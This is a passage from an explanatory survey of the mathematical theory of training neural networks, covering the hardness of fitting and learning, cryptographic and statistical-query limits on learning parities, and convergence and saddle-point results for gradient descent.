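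The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that every efficient training method will fail on some sets of examples as d grows, but it gives no reason to think that photographs or sentences resemble the sets that encode set-splitting problems.

### ReLU and smooth units

Blum and Rivest expected their result to hold for smooth units but left the question open. The answer depends on the unit. The fitting problem is trivial for some S-shaped functions, but later researchers proved that it is hard for three-unit sigmoid networks under conditions on the output weights and the required accuracy.

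*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) surveys the theory for ReLU units, which is fuller. If a single ReLU unit can fit the examples perfectly, finding the weights is easy, because each example gives a linear equation or inequality. Surbhi Goel and colleagues proved in 2021 that if it cannot, finding the weights with the lowest squared error is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

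*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023), by Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich, proves that training ReLU networks is NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed and the numbers of hidden units and examples grow. If the number of hidden units is also fixed, a 2018 algorithm by Raman Arora and colleagues finds the lowest training error in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

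Finding the best weights may be harder than any problem in NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers expect this problem to lie outside NP. If it does, there is not always a short, quickly checkable proof that good weights exist. Their networks had unusual connection patterns, but *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends the result to fully connected networks with a hidden ReLU layer. The result holds even with only two output units, but with one output the problem is in NP.

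*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest such network for a given target is NP-hard, even with a single input.

### The escape: train a larger network

All these proofs fix the network in advance or ask for the smallest or best one. In practice, people can train a bigger network. Hornik and colleagues showed in 1989 that a network with n hidden units can fit any n examples with distinct inputs. Such a network can fit the set-splitting examples whether or not the puzzle has a solution, so we can't use the fit to determine whether a solution exists, and the reduction fails.

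Blum and Rivest showed that training the three-unit network is also NP-complete if the output unit must compute XOR and the inputs may take three values. But a single unit that receives the original inputs and the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples that this network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights efficiently. They concluded that the choice of network and input coding matters. Brand and colleagues proved a similar result for small ReLU networks. For every network of fixed size, there is another of the same depth that can compute at least as much and can be trained to its lowest error in polynomial time.

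A harder question than fitting the examples is whether an efficient method can predict the labels of new inputs when a small network labeled the examples. The method may use any network, or something other than a network. It must achieve both claim 5 (feasible time) and claim 6 (correctness on new inputs).

In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) explain why NP-completeness is little help in proving hardness for this learner. Reductions work by constraining the form of the answer, but this learner's answer can take any form. Daniely and Vardi think a proof of hardness from P ≠ NP is unlikely without a dramatic breakthrough. All the known proofs instead assume that some cryptographic problem, or some problem with randomly generated cases, is hard.

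### Codes that a network can read but no one can learn

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found the connection with cryptography in 1989. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore make labelled examples by encrypting a random bit and using the encrypted text as the input and the bit as the label. If a small network with the key built into its weights can decrypt, then good weights exist. But a learner that predicted the labels of new inputs from such examples would be decrypting messages without the key, whatever kind of predictor it used. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) treats this as one of three main routes to such results, along with pseudorandom functions and problems that are hard on average.

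Kearns and Valiant proved their results for threshold networks with a fixed number of layers, assuming that it is hard to break the RSA encryption system and to factor certain large numbers. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov extended this to networks with only one hidden layer of threshold units and an AND at the output. They assumed that it is hard to find short vectors in a lattice, the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basic vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, the shortest vector is difficult to work out from a description of the grid.

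In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) linked the difficulty of learning such networks to a problem about lattices. The inputs are well behaved, with each number drawn independently from a bell curve (Gaussian inputs). The label is a zigzag function of the input's position along a secret direction, plus a tiny amount of random noise. A hidden ReLU layer can produce the zigzag because each unit contributes one bend, and the number of units needs to grow only slightly faster than the square root of d, the number of values in each input. Without the secret direction, the labels look like noise. The paper proves that a polynomial-time learner that predicted the labels even slightly better than guessing their average would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice.

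Daniely and Vardi assumed instead that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one, computing each new bit from a small, fixed number of the old ones. No efficient method can tell the result from truly random bits. In their proof, each training example gives the positions of the old bits used to compute one new bit, and its label is that new bit. An efficient learner that could predict the labels could therefore tell them from random bits, contradicting the assumption.

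Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved hardness for Gaussian inputs without adding noise to the examples. They relied on an assumption called learning with rounding, that weighted sums of a secret list of numbers look random once we keep only their remainders after division by a fixed number and round them. They started from a function of bits that is hard to learn under this assumption, and used the sign of each Gaussian number as a bit. ReLU networks can't compute the sign exactly near zero, because their output has no sudden jumps, so Chen and colleagues built networks that detect inputs containing a number close to zero and output zero for them. Examples made of bits can then be converted into Gaussian ones, so an efficient learner for these networks would also learn the original function, which contradicts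 the assumption.

| Result | Networks | Inputs | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | threshold units, fixed number of layers | set by the encryption | breaking RSA, factoring |
| Klivans and Sherstov | one hidden layer of threshold units | strings of bits | short vectors in lattices |
| Daniely and Vardi | one hidden layer | strings of bits | detecting local pseudorandom generators |
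| Daniely and Vardi | three hidden layers | Gaussian | detecting local pseudorandom generators |
| Chen and colleagues | two hidden layers | Gaussian | learning with rounding |
| Li and colleagues | one hidden layer, slightly noisy labels | Gaussian | short vectors in lattices |

### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic published lattice results that its AI had found. One, a quantum algorithm, solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two problems behind much of the new cryptography, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is far too slow to use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, judged that the algorithm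 does not break lattice-based cryptography.

Ring-LWE and Module-LWE use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient, while the theorems about learning use unstructured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for them. The assumptions of Klivans and Sherstov, of Chen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues therefore still stand. Chen and colleagues' theorem would be the most vulnerable to a similar attack on unstructured lattices, because in its basic form it needs learning with rounding to resist even quasi-polynomial algorithms.

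The lattice results don't bear on factoring or on local pseudorandom generators. A large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently using a method known since the 1990s, so Kearns and Valiant's theorem limits only learners that run on ordinary computers.

### Why gradients reveal almost nothing about a hidden parity

Some tasks are hard for gradient descent even though another method solves them easily. One example is learning parity, where each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of the inputs in an unknown subset. Training has to find the right subset among 2^d possibilities.

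If the error on each example is ½(p − y)², where p is the network's output and y is the label, then the slope of the average error with respect to any weight is the average of (p − y)g over all inputs, where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. This equals the average of pg minus the average of yg, and only the average of yg depends on the subset.

For d = 2 we can compute it in full. Suppose a ReLU hidden unit has total x₁ + x₂ + 1 and an output weight of 1. In the slope for the weight on x₁, g equals x₁ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

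| Input (x₁, x₂) | g | Empty subset | Subset {1} | Subset {2} | Subset {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average of yg | | ¼ | ¾ | −¼ | ¼ |

The squares of the four averages add up to 1/16 + 9/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 = ¾, which is also the average of g². The two are equal because any two different parities agree on half the inputs and disagree on the other half, so their product averages to zero and they behave like perpendicular axes. The averages of yg are the coordinates of g along these axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared coordinates add up to the squared length of g, which is the average of g².

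The same holds for every d, but the total is now divided among 2^d subsets, so the average squared signal per subset is the average of g² divided by 2^d. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved a bound for all the weights together. For any network at any weights, the variance of the gradient across subsets is at most G²/2^d, where G² bounds the average squared length of the output's gradient. The part of the gradient that depends on the subset is therefore typically at most about G/33,000 with d = 30 and G/10¹⁵ with d = 100.

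The shares can be unequal. In the table, the subset {1} gets most of the total. A network can learn parities of a few inputs because its gradients may favour small subsets, but most subsets contain about half the inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to compute any of these parities. At around d = 30, training made no progress beyond random guessing in a reasonable time. They attributed this to the error surface being almost the same whichever subset is right, not to bad local minima or saddle points.

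Elementary algebra solves the same task. If the example 101 has an odd label, exactly one of inputs 1 and 3 belongs to the subset. Each example gives an equation like this, and a few more than d random examples usually determine the subset.

### The statistical-query bound

Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, published in 1998, extends this argument from gradients to every method that learns only from averages. The learner can choose any function that maps an input and its label to a number between −1 and 1, and receives its average over the data with an error of up to τ.

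The Pythagorean argument shows that for any such query, at most 1/τ² subsets, out of 2^d, can move the average by more than τ from its random-label value. For the rest, the random-label value is an acceptable reply. If the learner receives that reply every time, each query eliminates at most 1/τ² subsets. Finding the right subset therefore takes about τ² × 2^d queries. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, that is about 10²⁴ queries. This bound needs no assumption about cryptography or P and NP.

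Each slope in gradient descent is an average over the examples, so gradient descent with limited precision fits the statistical query model. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at a time. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) cites a 2021 proof that this method has exactly the power of statistical queries if it uses large batches or low-precision gradients.

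The bound applies to a subset that the learner doesn't know in advance. It doesn't explain why training also fails on one fixed parity, such as the parity of all the inputs, because somebody could build a network that already contains the answer. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with slight random disturbances learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a certain size.

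### A network that can imitate any efficient learner

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict the results above. If any efficient algorithm can learn a type of task from examples, then stochastic gradient descent, using one example at a time, can train some network of polynomial size to learn it almost as accurately in a polynomial number of steps. Such tasks include parity on an unknown subset.

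The network and its starting weights are purpose-built. Some parts of the network carry out the steps of the algorithm and keep their weights during training. Other weights serve as memory, arranged so that each training step writes the intended value into them. Gradient descent changes nothing when the network's answer is already right, so the network would ignore some examples and learn from a distorted sample. Abbe and Sandon corrected for this by adding random bits to the inputs. The starting weights don't depend on which parity is the right one, so the network still has to learn it.

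This doesn't conflict with the limit on averages, because a single example is not an average. Its slope for a weight is (p − y)g, so changing the label from +1 to −1 changes the slope by 2g, however large d is. Each example therefore provides a whole equation about the subset, and a suitably built network can store and solve these equations. When gradient descent averages over all inputs, the slopes from individual examples cancel almost completely. In the same paper, Abbe and Sandon proved that full gradient descent fails on parity with any network of polynomial size and any starting weights. If the size of the steps is bounded and each step includes even a tiny amount of random noise, then for large d, fewer than 2^(d/10) steps leave it at most 2^(−d/10) better than guessing.

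The theorem is also consistent with the cryptographic results. It guarantees only that the network can match an efficient learner where one exists, so it doesn't apply if no efficient algorithm can learn to read the code.

Abbe and Sandon's result is a learning theorem, because it proves that a stated training rule succeeds under stated conditions. It is also very broad. But the network learns by running another learning algorithm that is programmed into its starting weights, and Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no practical reason to use the network instead of that algorithm. We learn little from the result about ordinary networks that start from random weights.

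Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, warn that statistical-query bounds are only a rough guide to stochastic gradient descent, because the bounds allow the errors in the averages to be as misleading as possible, and real errors are not. They prove directly that standard stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks, using one example at a time, cannot learn certain periodic functions in a number of steps polynomial in d. The useful signal in each step is so weak compared with the randomness of the example that the weights move almost at random and rarely line up with the direction the function depends on.

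### What a theorem can still promise

If their assumptions hold, these results rule out any guarantee that training will solve every solvable problem in feasible time. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that they had no such guarantee. The proofs for a fixed network rely on NP-completeness, and the proofs for a learner free to use a larger network or another method rely on cryptographic assumptions.

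Every one of these proofs depends on a family of tasks broad enough to include, in disguised form, a puzzle, a code or an unknown parity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same limit in Klivans and Sherstov's theorem, which covers learning without assumptions about the data and does not show that practical networks are unlearnable. A theorem can still guarantee success for particular data or tasks, as the perceptron theorem does for separable examples with a wide margin.

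*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for labels produced by one hidden layer of ReLU units with Gaussian inputs, provided that every output weight is positive. Chen and colleagues had listed this as an open problem in 2022. The algorithm measures averages that grow when a trial direction is close to the incoming weights of some hidden unit. When all output weights are positive, every unit pushes these averages the same way, so the units' contributions cannot cancel. With mixed signs they can, and Li and colleagues proved that the problem is hard if there are also weights on the constant input and slight noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the case with mixed signs but no noise and no constant input as still open.

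## Proofs that gradient descent settles down

Claim 3, that gradient descent settles at a stationary point, is the weakest claim about what training reaches. The stationary point may be a bad local minimum or a saddle, so the trained network may be useless. Even so, until 2026 nobody had proved how quickly the gradient must shrink in networks of arbitrary width and depth. The textbook proof is short, but it relies on a property that networks with hidden units lack.

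### The descent lemma

Let g be the gradient and |g| its length. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose it is at most K everywhere, so that moving the weights by a distance s changes the gradient by at most K × s.

At the beginning of a downhill step, the error falls at a rate of |g| per unit of distance. After a distance s the rate is still at least |g| − Ks, so over the whole distance the error falls by at least |g|s − Ks²/2. A step of gradient descent has length η|g|, which gives

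fall in error ≥ η|g|² × (1 − ηK/2).

The descent lemma applies when the gradient g changes by at most K times the distance the weights move. If the learning rate η is 1/K, every step lowers the error by at least |g|²/(2K). If η is above 2/K, the lemma no longer guarantees that the error falls, although large networks often train successfully at such learning rates.

The error cannot go below zero, so these falls cannot add up to more than the starting error E₀. This means |g|² must be at most 2KE₀/T at some point in the first T steps. For example, with K = 4 and E₀ = 1, |g|² must reach 0.01 or less within 800 steps. A bound a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps, and the number of weights doesn't appear in the formula.

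### Two weights are enough to break it

The network with two weights and error (1 − ab)² has no such K. The error is zero along the curve ab = 1, where its curvature in the steepest direction is 2(a² + b²). This curvature is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, and it grows without limit farther along the curve.

A fixed learning rate can therefore fail badly. Take a = 10 and b = 0, where the output is 0 and the error is 1. The error's slope is 0 for a and −20 for b. With η = 0.1, the first step moves b to 2, so the output becomes 20 and the error 361. The second step moves a to 2.4 and b to −36, and the error rises above 7,600. With η = 0.005, the first step moves b to 0.1 and the error is zero. But 0.005 is too large if a starts at 100, and no fixed η is small enough for every starting point.

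Proofs for very wide networks avoid the problem because the weights barely move in the lazy regime, so the curvature stays bounded. Another remedy is backtracking, which tries a large step and shortens it until the error falls by at least a set fraction of the drop the slope predicts. *Backtracking gradient descent method for general C¹ functions* (Truong and Nguyen, 2018) proved that with backtracking, either the weights diverge to infinity or the steps shrink to zero. If the surface also has at most countably many stationary points, weights that don't diverge to infinity converge to one of them.

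Even the two-weight network fails that last condition, because its solutions form a continuous curve. But Truong and Nguyen cite an earlier proof that doesn't need the condition for analytic functions, which are functions that equal a power series near every point. Networks of logistic or tanh units are analytic, so part of claim 3 had already been proved for them. The remaining case was that the weights grow without bound, as they seemed to in the failed XOR runs of 1985. These results also gave no general rate of convergence.

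### A rate for any smooth network

*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) replaces the constant K with a bound that grows with the weights. The theorem covers feedforward networks of any width and depth, with any data and any starting weights. The units must be smooth, so it applies to logistic units, tanh units and smoothed versions of the ReLU, but not to the ReLU itself. The error can be the squared error or the usual measure for yes-or-no classification.

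Let |W| be the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Mu and Klabjan proved that the curvature of an L-layer network is at most a polynomial in |W| of degree 2L − 2, multiplied by a factor that depends on the current error.

This degree follows from backpropagation. The slope of the output with respect to a weight in layer ℓ is the forward signal entering that layer times the backward signal reaching it. The forward signal has passed through ℓ − 1 layers of weights and the backward signal through L − ℓ, so their product grows at most like |W| to the power L − 1. The curvature of the squared error contains the square of that slope, which gives the degree 2L − 2. For the two-weight network the degree is 2, which agrees with 2(a² + b²).

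The learning rate then has to shrink as the weights grow. Mu and Klabjan set it before each step to

η = 1 / [C × (1 + √E) × (1 + |W| + |W|² + … + |W|^(2L−2))],

where E is the current error and C depends on the depth, the width, the largest input and the type of unit. The rule uses only quantities that are known before the step, and it guarantees that the error falls every time. In the two-weight network, it makes η about 50 times smaller at (10, 0) than at (1, 1), and the curvature is also about 50 times greater there.

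However, the constant C makes the rule's step size η much smaller than necessary. For the two-weight network, C is 8,192, so the rule gives η ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ at (10, 0), about 1/9,000 of the 0.005 that solved the task in one step. For ten layers of 512 units, η is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ whatever the weights are.

It remains to show that the learning rates don't shrink so quickly that training stops short. Let S be the sum of all the learning rates used so far. The falls in error limit the smallest squared gradient to at most 2LE₀/S, so S has to keep growing. Mu and Klabjan prove that it does by induction, but a rough calculation gives the same answer:

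- The falls in error also limit how far the weights can travel, to a distance of at most √(2LE₀S). So |W| grows no faster than √S.
- Each new learning rate is then at least about 1/S^(L−1), up to a constant.
- If S increases by 1/S^(L−1) at every step, then S^L increases by a roughly constant amount, and after T steps S is about T^(1/L).

The smallest squared gradient in the first T steps is therefore O(1/T^(1/L)), meaning at most a constant times 1/T^(1/L).

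This rate gets much worse with depth. To make the bound a hundred times smaller, a network with two layers needs 100² = 10,000 times as many steps, and one with ten layers needs 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as many. At a billion steps per second, 10²⁰ steps would take about 3,000 years. If the weights happen to stay within a fixed distance of zero, the textbook rate applies and a hundred times as many steps are enough.

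The theorem gives only an upper limit on the time, and nobody has shown that deep networks need this long. Mu and Klabjan looked for a slowdown with depth in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. To vary the depth without changing the number of weights, they used nearly the same weights in every layer. The deeper networks trained more slowly, and Mu and Klabjan concluded that the dependence on L is "indeed fundamental", at least for the general class of models they consider. This conclusion is too strong, because a slowdown in a few runs doesn't establish a rate of 1/T^(1/L), and they list the question as open. They also used batches of 512 images and replaced C with a factor they tuned, so they tested the form of the learning-rate rule and not the theorem.

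The two-layer network was an exception. Its error fell quickly and then levelled off at a higher value than the other networks' errors. When Mu and Klabjan trained it for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, its weights kept growing although the error had almost stopped changing.

### What "any starting point" allows

Training from equal weights never solves XOR. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds from any starting point but shows only that the gradient goes to zero. If all the weights start at zero, the XOR network's gradient is zero before training begins. If the weights start equal but not zero, training heads for a point where a network with a single hidden unit can improve no further, and the gradient is zero there too.

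The conclusion also holds for the XOR network whose hidden weights grow forever, because its gradient shrinks towards zero. Mu and Klabjan deliberately include this case, which they call a stationary point at infinity. Their theorem is therefore slightly weaker than claim 3 in its plain form. It shows that the gradient becomes as small as we like at some steps, but not that the weights settle.

### Almost every starting point, and transformers

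*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026), published two months earlier, covers more kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention blocks to combine information from different parts of the input. The theorem assumes a fixed learning rate and holds for almost every starting point, meaning that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of weights, just as a line takes up no area on a plane. The units must be analytic, which again excludes the ReLU, and the inputs must come from a continuous distribution.

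For Wang's main examples, the theorem also requires one layer near the output to have more than n × d hidden units. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with n = 50,000 images of d = 3,072 numbers each, that is 153.6 million units, with over 900 billion weights going in and out. Hornik and colleagues' construction, which sets the weights by hand, needs only 50,000 units to fit 50,000 examples. Wang points out that the other layers can be narrow and that the condition may be stricter than necessary. Mu and Klabjan reply that such a width never occurs in practice.

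Extra width matters because it affects when the gradient can be zero. Each output on each training example has a list of slopes, one for each weight. The gradient of the error is the sum of these lists, each multiplied by the difference between that output and its target. If the lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, the sum can be zero only if every output is exactly on target. A sufficiently wide layer makes the lists independent except on a set of weights with no volume. Wang concludes that every stationary point outside this set is a global minimum with zero error.

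The two-weight network is a small example of this. The derivatives of its output ab with respect to a and b are b and a, so the error's gradient is −2(1 − ab)(b, a). The pair (b, a) is zero only at a = b = 0, so the exceptional set is that single point. At every other stationary point, 1 − ab is zero, so the network has solved the task.

This comes close to a learning theorem, but training can approach a point in the exceptional set without ever entering the set. The two-weight network does this whenever it starts with a = −b and takes small steps. Those starts form only a line, but Wang's theorem doesn't show that starts that lead to the exceptional set are always so rare, and Wang says the theorem does not guarantee a global minimum.

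Wang's theorem about training is also limited because it shows only that the gradient falls to a chosen tolerance ε, and the error can still be large at that point. Before the gradient reaches ε, each step multiplies the error by a factor below 1, but the factor may approach 1 as the lists of slopes become nearly dependent. For example, the factors 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on are all below 1, yet their product never falls below one half.

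The tolerance also keeps the weights within bounds. If η is small enough for the descent lemma, a step of length η|g| lowers the error by at least η|g|²/2. While |g| is above ε, the error therefore falls by at least ε/2 for every unit of distance the weights travel. Since the error starts at E₀ and cannot go below zero, the weights can travel at most 2E₀/ε. With E₀ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 200.

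Wang's version of this argument uses what he calls a local relaxed dissipative condition. Choose any stationary point w* as a reference. The condition is that

g·(w − w*) ≥ −ρ|g|²

at all weights w in a region around w* where the gradient is above the tolerance. In words, the downhill direction may point away from w*, but only to a limited degree. On a convex surface it never points away from the minimum, and ρ can be zero. Wang proves that every error function with a continuous gradient satisfies the condition for some ρ no larger than the radius of the region divided by ε, so the condition rules out hardly anything. The cost falls on the learning rate. A larger ρ means a larger region, which may contain sharper curvature and so require smaller steps. Unless the surface is kinder than this worst case, a stricter tolerance needs a smaller learning rate.

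Mu and Klabjan avoid both the width condition and the tolerance by changing the learning rate during training. But they prove nothing about global minima, and their theorem doesn't cover transformers. Both theorems are about gradient descent that uses all the training examples at each step. Wang leaves training on batches, and popular variants such as Adam, to future work.

### Saddle points repel almost every path

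The gradient is small near saddle points, so a guarantee of a small gradient doesn't rule them out. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) showed in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, where the surface curves downwards in at least one direction.

Near the two-weight network's saddle at a = b = 0, each training step multiplies the sum a + b by about 1 + 2η and the difference a − b by about 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, the sum grows by a fifth and the difference shrinks by a fifth. Training ends at the saddle only if the sum starts at exactly zero. If the sum starts tiny but nonzero, training escapes after a delay, and making the starting sum a thousand times smaller lengthens that delay by only about 38 steps.

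The general proof has two parts. Close to a strict saddle, the weights from which descent converges to it lie on a surface with at least one dimension fewer than the whole space, so they take up no volume. Training could also start far away and land on that surface later, but Lee and colleagues use the curvature bound K to show that such starting points take up no volume either. If η is below 1/K, two different weight settings can never step to the same place. The distance between them would have to equal η times the difference between their gradients, which is always smaller than that distance. Each step can therefore be reversed, and reversing it turns a set with no volume into another set with no volume.

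This fills one gap in Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers's argument about the simplest XOR network, because the starting weights that lead to a strict saddle also take up no volume. The other gap remains, because the theorem applies only when the weights converge. The theorem also requires K, the global bound that networks lack.

Later papers relaxed these conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that form continuous families and includes an example without a global curvature bound. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to several other methods that use only gradients, such as updating one block of weights at a time. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) proves that a version of backtracking also avoids strict saddles for almost any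 initial step size.

The strictness assumption is harder to drop. The function x³ has a flat point at x = 0 with no downward curvature, although the function keeps decreasing to the left of it. With η = 1/3, gradient descent from any start between 0 and 1 converges to 0 without passing it, so a whole interval of starting points gets stuck. Networks can have such points too. With three weights in a row and error (1 − abc)², the error surface has no curvature at a = b = c = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply there. Lee and colleagues note that some such assumption is unavoidable in the worst case, because it is NP-hard to test whether a point with degenerate curvature is a local minimum.

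### Escaping can take exponentially long

Even when gradient descent eventually escapes saddle points, it can take impractically long. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of p variables to show this. With probability 1, gradient descent started at a uniformly random point in a cube stays well away from every local minimum of the function for a number of steps exponential in p. The same result holds for starting points drawn from a normal distribution.

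The function has 2^p equally good minima, and on the way to one of them gradient descent passes close to p saddles, one after another. As it leaves one saddle, it also moves closer to the path that leads straight into the next, so it comes nearer to each saddle than it did to the one before. Each escape therefore takes longer than the last by a constant factor. If the first escape took 10 steps and each later one took twice as long as the one before, escaping 20 saddles would take more than 10 million steps.

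A small change to the rule removes the delay. Whenever the gradient becomes small, the modified rule moves the weights a little in a random direction, unless it has done so recently. This pushes them off the path into the saddle, so all the escapes take about the same time. Du and colleagues prove that the modified rule gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in p. Training on batches also adds randomness, but earlier proofs of escape required noise in every direction, and Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that batch noise often doesn't meet this requirement.

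Du and colleagues built their function to produce this delay, and it isn't the error surface of a network. It shows that a smooth surface and a random start are not enough to guarantee claim 5, feasible time, but leaves open whether networks are delayed in this way.

### After the network fits the data

Weights can grow without limit even when training succeeds. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−q)), or a similar loss, where q is the label, +1 or −1, times the network's output. The loss on an example falls as q grows but never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every example correctly, scaling up the weights can therefore always lower the loss further, at least if the network is homogeneous. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks have this property if their units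 have no weights on a constant input.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analyzed training in this phase. They define the margin as the smallest q over all the examples, and normalize it by dividing by |W|^L so that scaling up the weights doesn't change it. For a single unit, L is 1 and the result is the margin γ of the perceptron theorem for the direction of the weights. They proved that the loss goes to zero, the weights grow to infinity, and a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin. Like a stationary point, such a direction need not be the one with the largest margin.

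The theorem covers ReLU networks only if the steps are infinitely small. For steps of ordinary size, it requires smoother units, such as ones that square their total input.

Progress is slow, because the norm of the weights, |W|, grows only like (log t)^(1/L) with training time t in a network of L layers. Between the thousandth and the millionth step, log t doubles, so the weights of a ten-layer network grow by about 7%. Lyu and Li trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 passes at a constant learning rate and reached a normalized margin of about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

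The theorem applies only once the total loss is below ln 2, about 0.69. An example with q ≤ 0 has a loss of at least ln 2, so a total below that means every example is already classified correctly. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) restates the theorem using the average loss per example, which must start below (ln 2)/n. For 50,000 examples, that is about 0.000014.

The perceptron theorem assumes that weights with a positive margin exist and proves that training fits the data. Lyu and Li instead assume that training has fitted the data and prove that the margin then tends to improve. To justify their assumption, they cited experiments in which image networks fit even random labels, and proofs that gradient descent fits the training data if the network is wide enough.

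## Proofs about the shape of the error surface

Gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle. So if an error surface has no bad local minima and all its saddles are strict, gradient descent should end at a global minimum whenever it converges, which is claim 4. Many researchers have therefore studied the surface alone, without following the path of descent. They proved that linear networks have no bad local minima. Nonlinear networks can have them at any width, although in wide networks a path along which the error never rises leads out of each one.

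### Linear networks with one hidden layer

In the two-weight network with error (1 − ab)², the solutions ab = 1 form the floors of two valleys, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The only other stationary point is a saddle at a = b = 0, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenôtre and Toubra (2026) use this network to show how gradient descent moves the weights. With infinitely small steps, a² and b² both change at the rate 4ab(1 − ab), so a² − b² stays constant and each path stays on one curve. From (2, −1), where a² − b² is 3, the weights move to (1.73, 0) and then to (1.82, 0.55), where ab = 1. At the saddle a² − b² is 0, so a path can reach it only if a² = b², and of those paths only the ones that start with a = −b can.

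Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the squared error of a linear network with d inputs, d outputs and one hidden layer of m ≤ d units has a single minimum, apart from changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. Every other stationary point is a saddle. Simulations had led several people to believe that local minima are not a serious problem for backpropagation, but Baldi and Hornik noted that nobody had proved anything to support this.

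For example, suppose a network has to reproduce its three inputs through one hidden unit. The inputs vary along three perpendicular directions, and the sums of their squares along these directions are 5, 3 and 1. The hidden unit can carry only one direction, and the error is the sum of the squares it loses. At a stationary point the network keeps one of the three directions or none, so the possible errors are 4, 6, 8 and 9. Only the points with error 4 are minima. At a point with error 6, the network keeps the second direction. Turning that direction by a small angle θ towards the first raises the sum of squares the network keeps from 3 to 3cos²θ + 5sin²θ, so the error falls.

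The point with error 8 has two such ways down, one towards each of the better directions. Baldi pointed out in a conference paper that lower saddles are harder to escape because they have fewer ways down.

The theorem assumes that no input is a linear combination of the others and that the amounts of variation the network could capture (5, 3 and 1 in the example) are all positive and different. Random data satisfy both conditions with probability 1. The restriction to linear units matters much more, because linear networks can compute only what a network without hidden units can. Baldi and Hornik also acknowledged that descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle, though simulations suggested this was unlikely.

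### Deeper linear networks

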